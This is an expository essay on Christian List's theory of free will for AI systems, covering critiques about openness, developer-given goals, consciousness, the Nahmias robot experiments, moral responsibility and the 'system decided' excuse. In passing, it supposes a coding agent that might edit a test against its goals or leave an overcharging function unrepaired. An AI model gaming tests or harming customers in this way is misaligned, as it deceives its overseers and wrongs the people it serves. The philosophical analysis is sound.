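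Wright's example is hypothetical for people but much less so for programs, because an engineer with a saved copy of the program's state is in roughly the same position as the detector. List could reply that the detector reading belongs to a finer level of description and leaves the coarser level as open as before. That reply is consistent, but accepting it means we have to keep saying that the green light "could" come on when we know that it won't and can work out why.

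Wright reports that List, in correspondence, answered a related criticism by saying that responsibility belongs to the agential level, so we should assess claims about it there. Wright agrees that List's notion of possibility is the right one for explaining behaviour, but he objects that people may have a different notion in mind when they hold someone responsible, since a theory can explain a practice without justifying it.

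### Does openness cost the agent control?

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, raises the opposite objection, that the possibility of acting otherwise can look like a loss of control. If an agent has good reasons to do one thing and no good reason to do another, but might do the second anyway, it is less able to act on its reasons. A small chance of editing the test against its own goals would not make the coding agent freer.

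List and Rabinowicz answer that a free action must be both one of several possible actions and one that the agent endorses. Kokko asks whether the agent could still do something it doesn't endorse. If it could, Luther was merely lucky that he didn't recant. If it couldn't, a full description of the agent, including what it endorses, allows only one outcome, and the agential level is deterministic after all.

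Kokko accepts the second alternative and proposes to amend List's theory. The agent should have several options open to it, while the process that chooses among them should follow the agent's reasons and can be deterministic. This suits software well, since the coding agent has both edits as options and its goals lead it to the repair. The amendment also fits the decision-theoretic models that List relies on, which include several options but usually predict a definite choice.

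If List accepted the amendment, a chess computer would meet the second condition, because it also has several options open to it and a deterministic way of choosing among them. He would then have to exclude it on other grounds. He would also have to give up some of the openness he wants, because he insists that an agent can act irrationally, against its own preferences. Without the amendment, he still has to explain, in answer to Kokko, why being able to act this way makes an agent freer.

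### Goals that come from developers

Some philosophers think free will requires more than options and control. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya 2024) describes "source incompatibilists", who hold that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its actions and that determinism makes this impossible. Robert Kane is among those who also require alternative possibilities. An AI system seems clearly to fail the source requirement, because developers chose its training and thereby shaped its goals.

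List calls the extreme form of this demand "ultimate freedom" and sets it aside as unrealistic for both humans and machines. In the paper on AI, he also cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act for reasons of their own, even though they can look like puppets of outside forces. One could say the same of an AI system whose goals now guide its behaviour, wherever those goals came from.

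The comparison with humans is imperfect because parents influence a child's character but can't specify it in advance or rewrite it overnight, whereas developers can retrain a model to want something else. List's three conditions concern how a system works at the time it acts, so a system with newly rewritten goals could meet them as fully as before. Anyone who thinks such rewriting undermines freedom needs a further condition about where an agent's goals come from, one that ordinary human upbringing can satisfy.

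## Degrees of free will, consciousness, responsibility and design

List thinks systems can meet his three conditions for free will to different extents. A system's agency can be richer or narrower, and it can have more or fewer options and more or less control over what it does. In the final version of his paper on AI, he added that judgments of free will "may thus come in degrees".

One system can do better than another in one of these three respects and worse in a different one. A warehouse robot might have one goal and a handful of possible routes, with the goal reliably determining which route it takes. An office assistant built on a language model might be able to do thousands of different things but change course whenever there is a stray phrase in an email. The assistant has far more scope for choice, while the robot has more control. List doesn't say how to weigh one against the other,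 so we can't use his account to decide which is freer. We can use it to rank two systems only if one of them does at least as well as the other in every respect.

List ascribes no free will to the chess computer, though one might expect it to have a tiny amount if free will comes in degrees. He ascribes free will only where the agential explanation is clearly superior, so there is a threshold, with degrees above it. But the threshold will be blurry too, because one explanation can be slightly or greatly better than another.

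### Machines that wait for a prompt

A self-driving car stays parked until someone gives it a destination, and many chatbots write only when a user writes to them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should not regard such machines as acting on their own. He sees them as collaborating with humans, who "initiate, supervise, and manage" what their robotic partners do.

List replies that he ascribes free will to a system only while it is making choices. Between prompts, its agency may be dormant, like that of a hibernating animal. He also imagines systems with much longer active phases, such as a military drone that guards a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance, or a robotic pet that spontaneously seeks its owner's company. For List, the capacity to take initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

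AI systems have probably moved along that continuum since Nyholm wrote. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models are quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research. One of METR's measures is the "time horizon". Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is how long humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with a 50% success rate. The AI itself may take more or less time, but longer tasks usually require more decisions after the initial prompt.

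The hibernation reply only addresses who starts the activity. Nyholm also mentions supervision and management, which can continue throughout. But an employee whose manager assigns and checks her work still makes choices, so someone can be an agent while working under supervision. Nyholm's point is stronger when applied to who should be held responsible for the result, because whoever sent the drone out chose its task and may have been able to recall it.

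### Free will without experience

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. List holds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. To show that it isn't necessary, he uses the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically just like a human but feels nothing. The zombie would still act on beliefs and goals, choose between options and control its actions. To show that consciousness isn't sufficient, he imagines a passive "experience machine" that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything.

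List accepts that free will and consciousness usually go together in humans and other complex animals. He thinks this is a fact about the biological world, not something that follows from the two concepts. It would follow only if agency required consciousness, as some philosophers believe, but List prefers "thin" definitions that build in few assumptions. He also distinguishes free will from the feeling of having it. People could have the feeling even if free will were an illusion, and an unconscious system could have free will without the feeling.

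List's view that an agent can lack consciousness doesn't depend on whether zombies, exact physical copies of humans that lack consciousness, are possible. Dennett thought zombies were incoherent, and Carroll told List on Mindscape that he couldn't conceive of one either. But if they are impossible, it follows only that an exact physical copy of a human must be conscious, and an AI system isn't such a copy. A more practical example is a company, which List thinks can have beliefs and goals of its own although it feels nothing. He told Carroll that one could call such companies "zombie agents".

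List separates free will from consciousness, but he considers consciousness important and hard to explain. He said in the interview that he had expected to be a physicalist about consciousness, but came to believe in irreducible first-person facts that the impersonal scientific picture of the world leaves out. He finds free will much easier to study because an outside observer can investigate whether a system has representations, options and control. He said his hunch was that most people still think current AI systems are not conscious. He answered "Not at all" when Carroll asked whether he could imagine being friends with a language model.

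None of List's three conditions mentions experience, so it is unsurprising that a zombie could meet them. The example shows that his definition leaves out consciousness, but critics can still ask whether a definition of free will should include it.

### When people ascribe free will to robots

One reason to think it shouldn't is that most people seem to connect free will with consciousness. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2019) suggest an explanation. They propose that things have to matter to a free agent, and that nothing can matter to a being that feels no satisfaction, disappointment or guilt. They tested whether ordinary people think this way, building on Joshua Shepherd's finding that people were more likely to call a humanoid robot free and responsible if told it was conscious.

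Their first experiment used answers from 324 students at Georgia State University. Some read about future robots that look, talk and act just like humans, so that only something like an x-ray could tell them apart. One robot yells when a car door slams on its hand, and another hesitates between two breakfast cereals. Other students read about humans doing the same things. All the students then rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

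The students attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, even though both behaved identically. Their ratings did not differ detectably between robots that had learned their behavior and robots that were programmed with it. Students who thought the robots were conscious also rated them as freer, but this doesn't show that one belief caused the other.

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore randomly assigned 278 students to read either that the robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. The table shows the effect of describing the robots as conscious.

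| What students ascribed to the robots | Effect of describing them as conscious | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | Higher | F(1, 274) = 3.89, p = .05 |
| Basic emotions, such as fear | Higher | F(1, 274) = 13.73, p < .001 |
| Social emotions, such as guilt and pride | Higher | F(1, 274) = 6.89, p < .01 |
| Moral responsibility | No significant difference | F(1, 274) = 0.80 |
| Reasoning and reflection | No significant difference | F(1, 274) = 0.55 |

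The effect on free will was small, about 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, and only just statistically significant. When Nahmias and colleagues controlled for how much emotion each student ascribed to the robots, the effect almost disappeared, falling to 0.0034. Ascribing sensations such as smelling food made no significant difference of its own. This fits their theory that feelings matter more than sensations. But they didn't vary emotions separately from consciousness, so the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

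List can't dismiss these results by calling the public's intuitions irrelevant, because he appeals to common sense himself when he argues that free will requires alternatives. But he can reasonably reply that students who read that a robot felt nothing may have doubted that it met his own conditions, in which case the experiment doesn't reveal a further condition. We can't tell whether they did, because the researchers report only a combined free-will score for eight statements, including that the robots can make choices, could do otherwise and control their actions.

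### What responsibility requires besides free will

List treats free will as a descriptive notion that helps us explain what a system does, and moral responsibility as a normative one. He thinks free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but we don't hold chimpanzees morally responsible for what they do, since they largely lack moral cognition, the capacity to think about actions in moral terms.

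On Mindscape, List added that a responsible agent must also meet epistemic conditions, which concern what it knows. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle may understand that poisoning people is wrong, but she doesn't know that she is doing it. To be responsible, the coding agent in the online shop example would need to understand that overcharging customers wrongs them, and to know that leaving the function unrepaired would overcharge them.

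List leaves open what would count as moral cognition in a machine. A language model can discuss why overcharging is wrong, but he doesn't say whether this is enough or how to test for moral cognition. A test would presumably have to check whether moral considerations change what the system does, as well as what it says.

List has considered similar questions about companies. His co-author Pettit cites the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards. When many people each contribute a little to a disaster, their individual shares of the blame may add up to less than the harm seems to warrant. Holding the company responsible in its own right could make up the difference.

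But if responsibility requires free will, companies can be responsible only if they have it. A common objection, which Kendy Hess discusses in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014), is that they don't. Hess replies that companies act for their own reasons, an answer that suits philosophers who don't think free will requires the ability to do otherwise. In *Do group agents have free will?*, List argues that groups can also have free will in a sense that includes this ability. As with AI, he looks for alternatives at the level where we describe the company as an agent, not among the particles that make up its staff.

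List told Carroll that a company's beliefs depend on its members' judgments and on the rules for combining them, which he compared to a computer's operating system. This makes the parallel with AI quite close for agency and free will. It is weaker for responsibility, because a company can draw on the moral understanding of the people in it. A board of directors can recognise that a safety policy is wrong and change it, and a court can fine the company or imprison its directors. An AI system has no such members and usually owns nothing with which to pay a fine.

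List thinks companies can be responsible even though they are not conscious, so he can't consistently say that AI systems lack responsibility simply because they are not conscious.

Holding someone responsible usually means holding them to account for something they did earlier, which assumes that they are still the same agent. Companies mostly meet this assumption, but AI systems may not. List told Carroll that if a language model's personality is so volatile that it amounts to a series of brief agents, our normal understanding of responsibility breaks down. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer harmful advice on Monday, and on Tuesday the operator gives it new instructions and a new personality. Blaming Tuesday's chatbot may be like blaming someone who has just taken over a job for what their predecessor did, although the operator is still the same company.

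### Can developers say that "the system decided"?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, warns that List's account could help companies avoid blame. If any sufficiently complex AI system counts as free, a developer whose system causes harm could say "the system decided, not us".

List's wording leaves some room for this, because he thinks a system can be complex enough to warrant ascribing free will to it, and he declines to qualify the term as "functional". Lawyers might use the unqualified term in a company's defence, whatever List meant by it.

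If an AI system meets List's three conditions, his account allows a company to say that the system chose an action, but not that this excuses the company's own choices about how to train, test and release the system. The excuse works only if the one who decides bears all the responsibility, and List's account doesn't imply that. A system could have free will in his sense and be no more responsible than a chimpanzee. Even if the system were responsible, its developers could be too, just as a haulage firm that knowingly sends out an untrained driver shares the blame for a crash, although the driver chose how fast to go.

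The critique is also unreliable about what List thinks. It attributes to him a "reductionist causal model" in which higher-level descriptions are convenient summaries with no causal power. But his third condition requires an agent's intentional states to be difference-making causes of its actions, and he told Carroll that he is a non-reductive physicalist about free will. The critique cites two works by List, "Free will and artificial intelligence" (2023) and "Pragmatic Free Will for AI Systems" (2025). Neither appears among the recent papers on List's web page or in the bibliography of his paper on AI. The critique also gives the wrong title for the robot study by Nahmias and colleagues and cites it as a journal article, though it is a book chapter.

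The critique still offers a proposal worth considering, which separates functional autonomy, which today's AI systems have, from "strong free will", the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. Moral responsibility requires both strong free will and sensitivity to norms. List already separates free will from responsibility, so he and the critique disagree mainly about strong free will. The critique holds that revising goals in this way requires consciousness and emotions like guilt, and it relies on the robot experiments for support. But in the second experiment, describing the robots as conscious had no significant effect on how responsible people thought the robots were.

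### Explainability as a reason to build such systems

People often complain that AI systems are opaque. List takes up a definition of explainability as giving users understandable answers to questions like "Why did the model make this decision?" He argues that the demand for such answers gives developers a reason to build systems that meet his conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: users can make sense of a system more easily if it has stable states that work like beliefs and goals.
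- *Alternative possibilities*: people usually want to know why a system did one thing and not another, for example why a trading system made a trade when it could have held back.
- *Causal control*: an explanation that cites a system's beliefs and goals is informative only if its behavior actually varies with them.

If List is right, developers who want explainable AI may unintentionally build systems that have free will in his sense.

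The argument doesn't apply to every system. Suppose a bank's software automatically refuses any loan of more than five times the applicant's income. The bank can tell an applicant exactly why the loan was refused and what would have changed the outcome, without ascribing beliefs to the software. The thermostat is also easy to explain and, by List's own account, has no free will. Explainability therefore favors agents only where a task is too complex for simple rules like these. Even then, an explanation in terms of goals can be easy to understand but false if the system's behavior depends on something else.

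List says that anyone who wants AI systems to function as moral agents should welcome his conclusion, since free will is a precondition for moral agency. But someone might want a diagnostic system to explain its results without wanting it to be an agent at all. Stable goals are a drawback if they are the wrong ones, because the system will pursue them consistently. And a system could meet all three conditions while lacking moral cognition, so developers could make it freer in List's sense without making it any better at telling right from wrong.

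List's paper on free will sets no rules for which AI systems companies should build, where they may use them or who should pay when something goes wrong. In earlier work on AI and group agency, he proposed that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or an agreement transferred liability for the harm it might cause. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (Da Silva, 2022) summarises and disputes this proposal. A company that had accepted liability under such an agreement couldn't escape it by saying that the system decided.
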